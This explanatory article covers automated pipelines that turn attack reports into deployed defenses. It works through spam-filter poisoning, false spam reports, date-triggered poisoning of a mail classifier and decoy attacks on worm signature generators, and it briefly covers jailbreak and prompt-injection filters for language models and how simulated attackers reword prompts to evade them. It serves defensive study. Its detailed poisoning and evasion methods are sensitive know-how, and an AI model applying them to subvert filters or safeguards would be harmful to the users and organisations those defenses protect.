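# Risks of turning attack reports into deployed defenses without human review

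## How an attack report becomes a deployed defense

Security software has to deal with attacks that did not exist when it was released, and defenders keep up mainly by learning from attacks that have already happened. An attack report is a record of such an attack, used to build a new defense. It may be an email that an employee flagged, a capture of network traffic, a sample of malicious software, a bug report, or the log of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its makers trained or set it up to refuse). The resulting defense update may be a filtering rule, a block on a network address, a retrained classifier, a software patch, or a signature (a pattern that marks matching traffic or files as malicious).

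A specialist can read an attack report and write the update to the defense by hand, but many systems now do most or all of this work without one. Defenders automate partly because reports arrive faster than analysts can read them, and the backlog slows the response and lets real attacks through. Microsoft built its *Phishing Triage Agent*, an AI system that sorts reported emails, for this reason. Defenders also want a fix in place before other attackers copy the technique. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* for the pipeline they built at the network company Cisco.

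### The six steps

The loop from report to defense has six steps: report, labeling, generalization, testing, deployment and feedback. For example, an accounts clerk might receive an email about an unpaid parcel fee, with a link to a page that imitates the firm's sign-in screen. The loop starts when the clerk presses the "report" button.

At this point the firm has only a suspicion. Microsoft says that in most organizations, more than 90% of the emails users report turn out to be harmless, so a person or a program has to label each message as an attack or not. According to the email-security company Sublime Security's *Sublime's AI agents are just the tip of the platform*, an AI agent there now labels most user reports without an analyst. It passes confirmed attacks that existing defenses missed to a second agent, which writes rules. Every later step relies on the label. Swanda and colleagues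 point out that if a filter is allowed to wrongly block at most one harmless request in a thousand, a test collection that mislabels one harmless item in a hundred cannot show whether the filter meets that standard.

The hard part is writing a rule that generalizes. Blocking the clerk's exact message achieves little, since the next copy will have a new sender and a new link. The rule has to describe a class of messages, such as those that ask for a small parcel fee, come from a domain that has never written to the firm before, and link to a page with a password field. According to its documentation, *ADÉ*, Sublime Security's rule-writing agent writes rules that capture an attack's behavior instead of one sender or file. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, by the company's researchers Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), scores a rule as brittle if it relies on exact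 addresses or domains, which attackers can easily change. But a broader rule is more likely to match harmless mail.

To catch errors in a proposed rule, ADÉ searches the firm's own email, by default the last 14 days, for everything the rule would have matched. It then computes a precision score, which is the share of matched message groups that carry the label the rule targets. Suppose a rule against fake parcel notices matches 40 groups, of which 38 are malicious and two are genuine notices from a courier, for a score of 95%. The agent adds a condition that excludes this courier, searches again, and gets 36 matches, all malicious. The score is now 100%, but the evidence behind it is limited. Sublime warns that a small result set can inflate the score, and two weeks of old mail cannot include notices from a courier the firm will hire next month.

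Then the rule goes live and matching messages go into quarantine. Deployment can happen in stages. Cisco's pipeline runs a new signature on stored prompts, then on a staging copy of the product, then releases it gradually to customers, with older versions kept ready for instant rollback. Swanda and colleagues can also run an update in shadow mode, where it processes live traffic and the team studies what it would have flagged while customers stay on the old version.

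Finally, the effects of the rule become input for the next round. Attackers reword the parcel message, someone reports the new wording, and the loop starts again. The rule also quarantines the new courier's notices, which should lead to a correction if someone notices they are missing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical model of attack and defense in rounds, gives two conditions for the defense to improve. Each reported weakness must be repaired by the next round, and no later update may undo protection already achieved. Both conditions can fail in practice. A team may recognize an attack without having a working fix, and the defense may start failing an old test again even though the test is still in the database. Neither condition concerns harmless traffic, so a filter that blocked everything would satisfy both.

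### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive is something harmless that a defense treats as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it lets through. Defenders can see far more of their false positives than of their false negatives. Bertiger and colleagues write that practitioners very rarely count false negatives, because nobody knows which attacks went unnoticed. Their score for a rule averages its precision, which is the share of its matches that are attacks, with the share that are attacks no other rule found. If a rule has ten matches, of which eight are attacks and three of those are new finds, it scores (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55. The second term rewards a rule for finding attacks that other rules missed, but it doesn't measure how many attacks every rule missed.

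False positives are easy to underestimate when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. The filter blocks 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so about 91% of its blocks are wrong.

Most of the filter's blocks are wrong because attacks are a tiny share of all traffic. If p is that share (the base rate), d the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless requests blocked, then the share of blocks that are wrong is f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp). When p is tiny, f(1 − p) is much larger than dp, so improving d hardly helps. Even a filter that caught all 100 attacks would still be wrong in 91% of its blocks. Only lowering f makes a real difference. For half its blocks to be right, this filter could wrongly block no more than about one in 10,500 harmless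 requests.

Axelsson (1999) brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer on duty to learn to ignore them. When blocking is automatic, no officer checks the alarm, so a false alarm blocks harmless activity. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) still found no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers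 report precision and discuss false positives against the volume of harmless traffic.

There are two fair replies. First, attacks are not always rare. If 100,000 of the million requests were attacks, the same filter would block 95,000 of them and 900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its blocks would be wrong. Second, a match need not lead to a block. Sublime's expert-written rules normally send a message on for further triage by a model or an analyst, so Bertiger and colleagues do not expect perfect precision from them. This reply holds only while the triage stays in place, because a rule precise enough to flag mail for triage may be far too imprecise to quarantine it on its own.

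Automated loops can easily test a new filter on too few harmless samples. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes its own filters against prompt injection, in which an AI system obeys instructions planted in material it reads. The system's verifier accepts a new filter if it matches every sample of the new attack and no more than one of five harmless samples. A filter that wrongly matched a fifth of all harmless text would pass the harmless-sample check about 74% of the time. The system has a further check for over-broad filters, which in one experiment removed 20 of the 24 filters that the verifier had accepted. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of harmless requests takes about 3,000 harmless samples without a single match.

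Feedback can also raise the error rate. Liang and colleagues let a simulated attacker read four of the generated filters and reword each attack up to five times. Of 113 attacks that the filters had blocked, 38 then got through. The team fed these 38 back into the system, and the resulting update caught all of them, but the false positive rate on harmless test material rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. They call this increase minimal. If ordinary traffic resembled the test material, a single round of feedback would raise the number of wrongly blocked requests from about 4,000 to about 20,000 per million.

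### An attacker who writes part of the input

When a system builds defenses from attack reports, hostile input becomes part of its rules. Ordinary software also receives hostile input, but its rules change only when programmers edit them. The attacker wrote the parcel email, so its contents will shape the firm's next filter. This design creates three risks, which arise at different steps.

Poisoning means supplying crafted reports or training data so that the loop learns a wrong defense. The poisoned data enters with the report, may be caught at labeling, and does its damage at generalization. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known case to 2006. It concerned signatures against worms, programs that spread on their own between machines. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and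 colleagues, 2010) describes a simple form in which an attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary business mail. The filter retrains on it, associates those words with spam, and starts to block legitimate messages. Correct labeling does not prevent this, because the message really is spam. An attacker can also cause the opposite error by sending a harmless message built from the words of a planned spam campaign, which can train the filter to let the campaign through.

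The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on it that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a fraction ε of ordinary traffic. If the attacker controls a fraction β of the training data, only a fraction (1 − β)ε of the data consists of honest examples that show which rule is right. An attacker who supplies contrary examples in the same quantity makes both rules fit equally well, and no learning method can then tell them apart. This takes β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). For a filter that should err on no more than one request in a thousand, a poisoning rate of about one in a thousand is enough. The bound assumes that the attacker picks both the examples and their labels, and not every learning system fits the theory. But filtering rare attacks requires a very low error rate, and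 the lower the required rate, the less poisoned data an attacker needs to keep the filter from reaching it.

Adversarial triggering means provoking a defense on purpose so that it blocks or harms legitimate users. It becomes possible at deployment, because it needs only a live defense that acts automatically, even if the defense's rule is correct. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a system that blocks any machine that sends an intrusion. An attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, and the system blocks that machine. Attackers can also target the defender's budget. Liang and colleagues limit their system to ten filter-writing runs a day, with an hour between runs, so that a flood of attacks cannot run up the bill.

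A false-positive cascade is a wrong defense update that spreads to many machines or products before anyone stops it. The mistake usually happens at generalization or testing and becomes a cascade at deployment. Swanda and colleagues identify security vendors' own accidental false positives, some of which broke critical customer systems, as the main danger in updating a filter after release. An attacker can also exploit this channel, since a single poisoned contribution to a shared rule library could reach every installation that uses it.

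### Approval, undoing and no human role

People can be involved at different stages of this process, and product descriptions often don't make clear which. Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person approves a defense update before it takes effect. ADÉ requires this by default, with an analyst approving or rejecting the proposed rule after seeing its test results. Cisco's pipeline involves people more, because they write the signatures themselves.

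Being able to undo an update is a weaker safeguard than approving it beforehand. *ADÉ is now generally available*, by Williams, La and Perennial of Sublime, describes a mode in which the agent turns a reported email into an active rule without an analyst. The customer sets a minimum precision score, 99% by default, and any rule that meets it takes effect immediately. Anyone with access can switch the rule off later, but someone has to notice the harm first, and a quarantined invoice is easy to overlook because its recipient never saw it. Requiring approval lets the attack continue in the meantime, but without it a wrong rule can do harm until someone finds it.

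When no human is involved, the system also corrects its own mistakes. The system that Liang and colleagues built comes close to this on a single machine. In one setting, it deploys accepted filters immediately, and filters that cause false positives lose points and can be removed automatically. But experts must audit any filter before it is shared with other users' machines. Designers can therefore choose how much human involvement to require for each kind of update, and sometimes for each kind of input. For example, Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* sorts alerts by itself but uses analysts' feedback to adjust its verdicts only when someone has explicitly given and approved that feedback.

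## Spam filters that learn from incoming mail

Email filters have been turning reports into defenses without human review for more than twenty years, and recipients do much of the labeling. When someone marks a message as spam, the filter adds it to its training examples, and the next version blocks similar mail. Nobody approves that version before it takes effect. SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, learns by counting words, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

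### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks messages into tokens, which are mostly words. For each word it counts how many spam messages and how many wanted messages in its training set contain it. Let a be the share of the spam that contains the word, and b the share of the wanted mail that does. The word's raw score is

P = a / (a + b)

A score near 1 means the word occurs mostly in spam, and a score near 0 means it occurs mostly in wanted mail.

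Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has occurred only once, in a spam message, gets a perfect 1. SpamBayes therefore pulls every score toward a prior value x, and the pull weakens as evidence accumulates:

f = (s·x + n·P) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is the weight of the prior. With the illustrative values s = 1 and x = 0.5, the word seen once scores 0.75 instead of 1.

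To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5 and leaves out any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests. For k words,

H = the probability that a chi-square variable with 2k degrees of freedom exceeds −2 Σ ln f

S = the same probability with 1 − f in place of f

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

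If every f is close to 1, the logarithms in H are close to 0, so H is close to 1. S is close to 0, which makes the message score I close to 1. A message full of innocent words gets a score near 0. By default, SpamBayes treats a score up to 0.15 as wanted mail, a score above 0.9 as spam, and anything between as "unsure". Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, which users may not check.

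### Poisoning the filter with ordinary words

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker writes some of a spam filter's training mail (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). In their scenario, an organization pools everyone's messages and regularly retrains the SpamBayes filter on them, perhaps weekly. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and every attack message enters the training set labeled as spam.

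Attacks would be stronger if the attacker's mail were labeled as wanted, but assuming it is labeled as spam is realistic, since the messages really are spam. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, calls poisoning that leaves labels intact "clean-label" and notes that it passes inspections that would immediately expose a false label.

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages filled with ordinary words. One word's score does not affect another's, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack, and the ideal attack message contains every word that might appear in the victim's future mail.

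Suppose a building firm trains SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the word "scaffolding" occurs in 20 wanted messages and two spam messages. Then a = 2/5,000 and b = 20/5,000, which gives P = 0.09 and, with the illustrative prior, f = 0.11. The word is good evidence that a message is wanted. The attacker then sends 101 messages that all contain the word, for a poisoning rate of 1%. The word now occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, so a rises to about 0.02 while b stays at 0.004, and both P and f rise to 0.83. If the filter judged a short email by ten words with these counts, the email's score I would rise from about 0.001 to 0.99, and the filter would treat it as spam.

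The effect depends heavily on how common the word was before the attack:

| Training messages that contained the word | Score before | Score after 101 poisoned messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wanted, 100 spam | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 20 wanted, 2 spam | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The poisoned messages are 1% of the training set, but they outnumber the wanted messages that mention scaffolding five to one. The attack has the largest effect on words new to the firm, which SpamBayes would previously have ignored and now counts as almost conclusive evidence of spam.

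Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on a public collection of real mail, mostly from Enron's archive, with a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used a 98,568-word English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet version did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, it made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of wanted mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. A simulated ideal attack, containing every possible word, quickly sent all wanted mail to spam.

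The 1% figure understates the attacker's contribution. At a 2% rate, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. At 1% the ratio would be about 3.2, so the attacker supplied roughly three quarters of the words in the training set. SpamBayes does not account for this because it counts the messages that contain a word, regardless of their length. A person who opened one of these emails would notice its length at once, but Nelson and colleagues did not consider a user who inspects the training mail and removes unusual messages.

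The focused attack, which needs no such bulk, tries to make one expected message disappear, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails with an inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, though the paper prints 16%), an attacker who could guess only 30% of the target's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew most of the words succeeded about 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Each of the 20 emails accounts for five percentage points, so these percentages are imprecise, but the direction is clear enough. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applies the idea to online voting, describing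 how an attacker could make voters' spam filters silently suppress messages from the voting system.

### Two defenses and what they cost

Nelson and colleagues call their more successful defense Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before adding a message to the training set, the system measures how much it would harm the filter. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail it already has, trains one filter with the new message and one without, and compares their errors on the test messages. It repeats this five times with fresh draws and rejects the new message if the average damage is large.

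The test is sensitive because the training set is so small that a single candidate message makes up nearly 5% of the data. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of wanted messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, out of about 25 in the test set. Ordinary spam messages reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those numbers rejected every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

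That is a good result, but the trial was small, and no rejections in 120 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The defense also needs at least five extra training runs for every message considered. The test mail comes from the same pool that the defense is meant to protect, so an attacker who had already contaminated the pool would also be corrupting the test.

RONI could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets an email that has not arrived yet, and nothing in the test set resembles that email.

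The other defense leaves the poisoned messages in and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of wanted mail, but it tends to raise the scores of spam too, so the ranking of messages may survive even when the scores have shifted. The system trains on half of its mail, scores the other half, and sets new cutoffs from the results. For a possible cutoff t, it computes

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + wanted mail scoring above t)

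The defense sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 or 0.10 and the upper one where g is 0.95 or 0.90. In the experiment, this kept all wanted mail out of the spam category at every poisoning rate, though a moderate amount was labeled "unsure". But almost all spam was also labeled "unsure", even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The filter therefore no longer separated out most spam, which is close to what a spammer would want from the attack.

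### The dispute over real attacks

By 2008, vendors and programmers had argued for years about whether anyone could poison such filters in practice. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions matched the kind of filter each party sold or promoted. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a filter based on word probabilities, said it had little effect, as did the programmer Paul Graham, who had popularized the method. Graham-Cumming wasn't neutral either, since he came from POPFile, another filter based on word probabilities.

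Paul Graham argued that a spammer would need words that are especially innocent for each recipient, such as the names of friends or terms from work, and has no way of knowing them. This is a strong argument against trying to get spam delivered by padding it with innocent words. It is much weaker against an attack meant to make the filter block wanted mail, because the attacker can include every word without knowing which ones appear in the victim's correspondence.

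Graham-Cumming collected mixed evidence. In a 2004 test by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University, adding common English words to spam cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67%, so a third of the mail it marked as spam was wanted. Graham-Cumming also tried flooding a filter with spam messages that each held one meaningless word, to dilute the scores of real spam words. Although the filter retrained on its own classifications with no person involved, it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. The article concluded that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

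The SpamBayes developers were also skeptical when, in September 2004, they discussed an attack by Wittel and Wu, who had reported getting spam past SpamBayes by adding as few as 50 common words. Skip Montanaro could not see why it worked, since common words should score between 0.4 and 0.6, where SpamBayes mostly ignores them. Pitt (2004) replied in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* with a plan to run a similar test on personal mail. Montanaro's point holds for a filter with clean training data, but the dictionary attack gets around it by changing the scores.

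The Berkeley paper drew a brief, mild reaction on the SpamBayes mailing list when it came out. Mason, a co-author of the Dalhousie report, wrote in *interesting paper* (2008) that the attack closely resembled the one in that report and that no spammer seemed to have used it in the four years since. Mason suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from any one message, and thought RONI might be worth implementing. Eight days later, Van Gasse (2008) answered that training by hand already amounted to something like RONI, "just intuitively".

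Mason's observation is decent evidence about dictionary attacks, because emails the size of a dictionary are hard to miss. Spammers also have little incentive to mount these attacks. A spammer who wrecks a filter earns nothing until the victim switches it off, and then every other spammer benefits equally. The observation is much weaker evidence about focused attacks, because the victim of a successful one sees only that a bid never came and has no reason to suspect the filter.

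### False reports at large providers

Attackers found an easier way to manipulate the filters of large mail services such as Gmail, where they can label messages as well as send them. In 2007, *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described how Google used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", together with automatic verdicts, to compute a reputation for each sending address and domain. Gmail immediately labeled mail from senders with very low reputations as spam. Google also used the clicks to learn new rules.

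Many users never reported anything, and many rarely opened the spam folder to recover wanted messages. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as examples of wanted mail. Google used sampling heuristics to limit this. An attacker's organized false reports also have more influence when there are few honest ones.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found bots using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the spammers' addresses could keep sending longer. Their detection method, which grouped accounts by behavior, identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

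Bursztein (2018), a member of Google's anti-abuse team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt shifted the filter. The account shows that spammers do attack the training process, at least when a button lets them choose the label.

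Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or addresses can supply, comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a test on a fixed, curated set of known attacks and normal mail. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one component may not change the verdict. None of these measures requires a person to approve each update.

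The security company Kaspersky tested its own product against attacks that such checks ought to catch. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes DeepQuarantine, a neural network that examines the technical headers of an email and holds suspicious messages until the filters have time to update. Kaspersky's other filters label its training data automatically. In a focused attack, the testers added examples labeled as spam whose headers imitated one chosen company's mail, to see whether the retrained model would quarantine that company's real mail.

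The attack worked at a poisoning rate of about 5%. With more than 100 million emails in a training set, that means over 5 million attack messages, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice. The testers then tied the poisoned headers to a date, so that the model would misjudge the company's mail only on that day. This required a rate of only 0.1%, or about 100,000 messages out of 100 million. Academic tests often assume rates of 5% or more. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), which uses spam filtering as one of its test cases, assumes rates between 5% and 20%.

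Precision and recall (the share of spam caught) hardly moved in either case. The testers had put the same proportion of poisoned examples into the test data as into the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream of mail, so the poisoned model's errors counted as correct. Comparing the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail worked better. The testers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the whole distribution of scores has moved, and this exposed most of the poisoned models. It missed the attack whose trigger date lay a year ahead. The poisoned model behaves normally until that date, so running it on live traffic before release would not reveal the problem either. Kaspersky concluded that guarding against hidden triggers takes a detailed audit of the training data and tests of how well the model resists such attacks. A curated test set goes out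 of date as mail changes, and nobody knows how soon.

False reports can also hurt legitimate senders. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google's systems to take out a competitor, and advises against any direct link between user feedback and a penalty. Such a link is hard to avoid, as Gmail's rules for political mail in the United States show. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, reports that verified campaigns violate the policy if users mark more than 0.3% of their emails as spam over 14 days. Despite that headline, the program does not bypass the filters or guarantee a place in the inbox, according to *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026).

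Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* define the spam rate as the percentage of a sender's messages that recipients mark as spam by hand. A campaign that sent ten emails each to 10,000 Gmail users in two weeks would exceed the limit at 301 marks. Thirty-one opponents could supply these by joining the mailing list and marking every email. Google may well discount suspicious marks, as Bursztein recommends. But its appeal route, the *Sender Contact Form*, is for senders whose mail Gmail often classifies as spam despite a proportionally low number of user reports, and a campaign attacked this way would have a proportionally high number.

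## Worm signatures generated from captured traffic

Worms spread on their own, so they leave defenders far less time to respond than spam does. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software in 2003, infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005). The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds.

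Newsome, Karp and Song point out in *Polygraph* (2005) that experts at the time wrote signatures by hand from recorded traffic, typically hours or days after a worm's release. To avoid this delay, researchers built several systems between 2003 and 2006 that generate signatures from captured traffic without an expert, including Honeycomb, EarlyBird, Autograph, Polygraph and Hamsa. No such system was in wide use by 2006, so the evidence about their weaknesses comes from laboratories. That evidence is unusually detailed because the researchers published their algorithms and then attacked each other's.

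### How Polygraph writes a signature

The earliest of these systems looked for one long byte string that appeared in every copy of a worm but not in normal traffic. A polymorphic worm has no such string because it re-encodes itself for each new victim. Newsome and colleagues noticed that even a polymorphic worm must keep some content fixed to exploit a particular software flaw. It needs the keywords that make the server run the faulty code, and usually a value that overwrites an address in memory to give the worm control. They examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all required fixed content. These fixed pieces are often only two or three bytes long, and each also appears in harmless traffic, so Polygraph combines several of them.

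The attack report here is a flow, the data sent over one network connection. A flow classifier sorts flows into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. It might treat everything sent to a decoy machine with no legitimate visitors as suspicious, or everything from a computer that has been scanning the network. Polygraph's designers left the choice of classifier open and assumed that it would make mistakes. Polygraph extracts tokens, which are byte strings that recur across flows, from the suspicious pool and discards the other bytes.

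Suppose a server accepts requests that begin with "ASK" and may include a note. A flaw in its handling of notes lets a worm take over if the request also contains "zz#", which stands here for the overwritten address. The suspicious pool holds three flows, whose remaining characters are random filler:

```
ASK plum note=r7 zz#41
ASK 9kq note=tulip zz#oo
ASK 77 note=b zz#wfm
```

The shared tokens are "ASK", "note=" and "zz#". Now suppose the innocuous pool contains 1,000 requests. All of them contain "ASK", 300 contain "note=" and five contain "zz#". Two of those five also contain "note=", and in only one of the two does the note come first. The possible signatures then do very different amounts of damage:

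| Signature | A request matches if it contains | Harmless requests blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | "note=" | 300 |
| Best single string | "zz#" | 5 |
| Conjunction | all three tokens, in any order | 2 |
| Token subsequence | all three tokens, in the same order as the worm | 1 |
| Bayes | tokens whose scores add up to more than a threshold | 2 or 5, depending on the threshold |

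Polygraph builds the last three types. In a Bayes signature, each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of suspicious flows that contain it and the share of innocuous flows that do. With natural logarithms, "ASK" scores 0, "note=" scores 1.2 and "zz#" scores 5.3, so the worm's total is 6.5. A threshold of 6 blocks the two harmless requests that contain both "note=" and "zz#", and lowering it to 5 blocks all five that contain "zz#". Polygraph sets the threshold to catch as many suspicious flows as it can while staying under a fixed false positive rate on the innocuous pool.

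Newsome and colleagues made a known web server exploit polymorphic and tested the resulting signatures on 125,301 later requests recorded at an Intel laboratory. The longest shared string matched 92.5% of the harmless requests, the best single string 0.008%, the conjunction 0.0024% and the token subsequence 0.0008%. All four signatures caught every copy of the worm. The last three percentages represent about ten, three and one requests, so their order rests on very few cases. Three captured copies were enough to get the right signature every time. With only two, the signature included strings that they shared by accident, and it matched no other copy.

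A single stray flow ruins this simple form of the method. If the classifier puts an ordinary request without a note into the suspicious pool, the only token common to all four flows is "ASK", and a conjunction built on it would block every request. Polygraph therefore clusters the suspicious flows before it generates a conjunction or token-subsequence signature. It starts with each flow in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would match the least innocuous traffic. It stops when the signature from any further merge would match too much innocuous traffic.

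With clustering, Polygraph still generated the right signature from five worm flows mixed with many stray flows. Bayes signatures needed no clustering and worked until stray flows made up more than 80% of the pool. Above 80%, all three signature types began to block normal traffic. With 50 stray flows and five worm flows, the extra false positives were about 1% for the two exact types and 10% for Bayes. The stray flows in these tests were chosen at random from ordinary traffic, so the 80% figure measures how well Polygraph tolerates a classifier's accidental mistakes.

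### Decoys in the suspicious pool

A worm's author can also deliberately add harmless traffic to the pool of suspicious flows. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a hypothetical worm that sends a harmless decoy with each infection attempt. The decoy goes to the same target and resembles the infection attempt, but lacks the parts that would exploit the flaw. Classifiers that judge a flow by its source, destination or byte distribution will put both in the suspicious pool.

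Each decoy misleads the clustering by sharing some random filler with its own worm flow. The shared strings are longer and rarer than the worm's true fixed bytes, so merging a worm flow with its decoy appears to give the signature that matches the least innocuous traffic. Polygraph therefore merges each worm flow with its decoy and generates a signature that describes the filler, which no later copy of the worm contains.

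Bayes signatures ignore such one-off strings, so to mislead them the decoys also carry overlapping fragments of a phrase that occurs in 5% to 20% of ordinary requests. Each fragment gets a score, and the total for an ordinary request that contains the phrase includes the scores of all the fragments. That total can be higher than the worm's, in which case no threshold separates the two.

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They used the same web server exploit, 100,459 innocuous requests and one decoy per worm flow, or 50% noise. In one test of the Bayes signature, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also matched 11.74% of the innocuous pool, and any higher threshold missed every copy of the worm.

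Perdisci and colleagues then ran the attack repeatedly against all three signature types together. They counted a run as a success if neither exact signature matched the worm and the Bayes signature blocked more than 1% of innocuous requests. With one decoy per worm flow (50% noise), the attack succeeded in 44% of 45 runs using one pair of phrases and in 20% of 20 runs using another. With two decoys (67% noise), it succeeded in 62% and 85% of runs, respectively. They conclude that 50% noise defeats Polygraph in a majority of cases. That is true of most of the signature types taken singly, but at least one type still worked in more than half of the runs at that noise level. Newsome and colleagues had recommended generating all three types and using the best, so the two-decoy result is stronger evidence against Polygraph, and 67% noise is still below the 80% that Polygraph was supposed to withstand.

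Decoys are difficult to filter out because an attacker can switch between many phrases over time. A sample of 5,000 requests yielded around 300 phrases of suitable frequency. A defender who strips out every fragment of these phrases may also remove strings that genuine signatures need. Counting each byte of a request toward only one token would weaken the attack on Bayes signatures, though Perdisci and colleagues thought the attack might still work with carefully chosen phrases. They thought the remedy had to come earlier, from a classifier that analyzes what the traffic does to the machine that receives it.

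### Samples with correct labels that still mislead

A defender can identify real worm flows by running the server software under close observation and checking whether a request takes it over. This is too slow for all traffic but fast enough for labeling samples, and it would exclude any decoy that merely resembles a worm. Newsome, Karp and Song, who designed Polygraph, assumed the defender had such a classifier when they attacked their own system in the 2006 paper *Paragraph*. They gave the defender a suspicious pool that contained only genuine worm flows.

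In one attack, every copy of the worm carries extra strings that do nothing. A conjunction signature requires every string that the samples share, so it requires the useless ones too. The worm then drops one of them, and the signature stops matching. Each time the defender captures a new copy and corrects the signature, the worm drops another. With 400 such strings, the signature keeps failing until the defender has seen 400 samples.

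Another version needs no knowledge of when the defender updates. Each copy includes each of α useless strings with probability p. After s samples, α·pˢ of the strings will on average have occurred in every sample, and the signature requires them all. A new copy contains all of them with probability p raised to that number, so the share of copies that escape is

F = 1 − p^(α·pˢ)

If a worm draws on 400 useless strings (α) and includes each one in a given copy with probability 0.995 (p), about 242 of them are still in the signature after 100 samples, and 70% of new copies escape. Experiments with a real exploit matched the formula behind these figures. Hamsa, which stops adding tokens once a signature is specific enough, let only 5% escape in the same situation. An attacker who can also get decoys into Hamsa's pool regains part of that difference.

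Newsome and colleagues estimated how many machines a worm would infect during the delay. They modeled one million vulnerable machines, a defender who watches 1,000 of the internet's roughly four billion addresses, and corrected signatures that reach everyone instantly. Between one captured sample and the next, the worm finds about a thousandth of the machines it has not yet infected. An ordinary polymorphic worm, for which the defender needs five samples, infects 4,990 machines. The worm that drops its useless strings one at a time infects 330,000, and the random version infects 305,000. Real signatures take time to distribute, so in that respect the model underestimates infections. But it also assumes that the defender never recognizes the trick and changes the algorithm, which a person watching 400 updates fail would presumably do.

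Bayes signatures resist both attacks, because a worm flow can exceed the threshold without containing every token. They fail against a worm whose copies each carry some of the strings that mark a particular kind of legitimate request. Those requests contain all of the strings, so they score higher than the worm. The defender can either let every copy of the worm through or block the legitimate requests too, and collecting more samples does not help. An attacker who wants legitimate traffic blocked can choose which kind.

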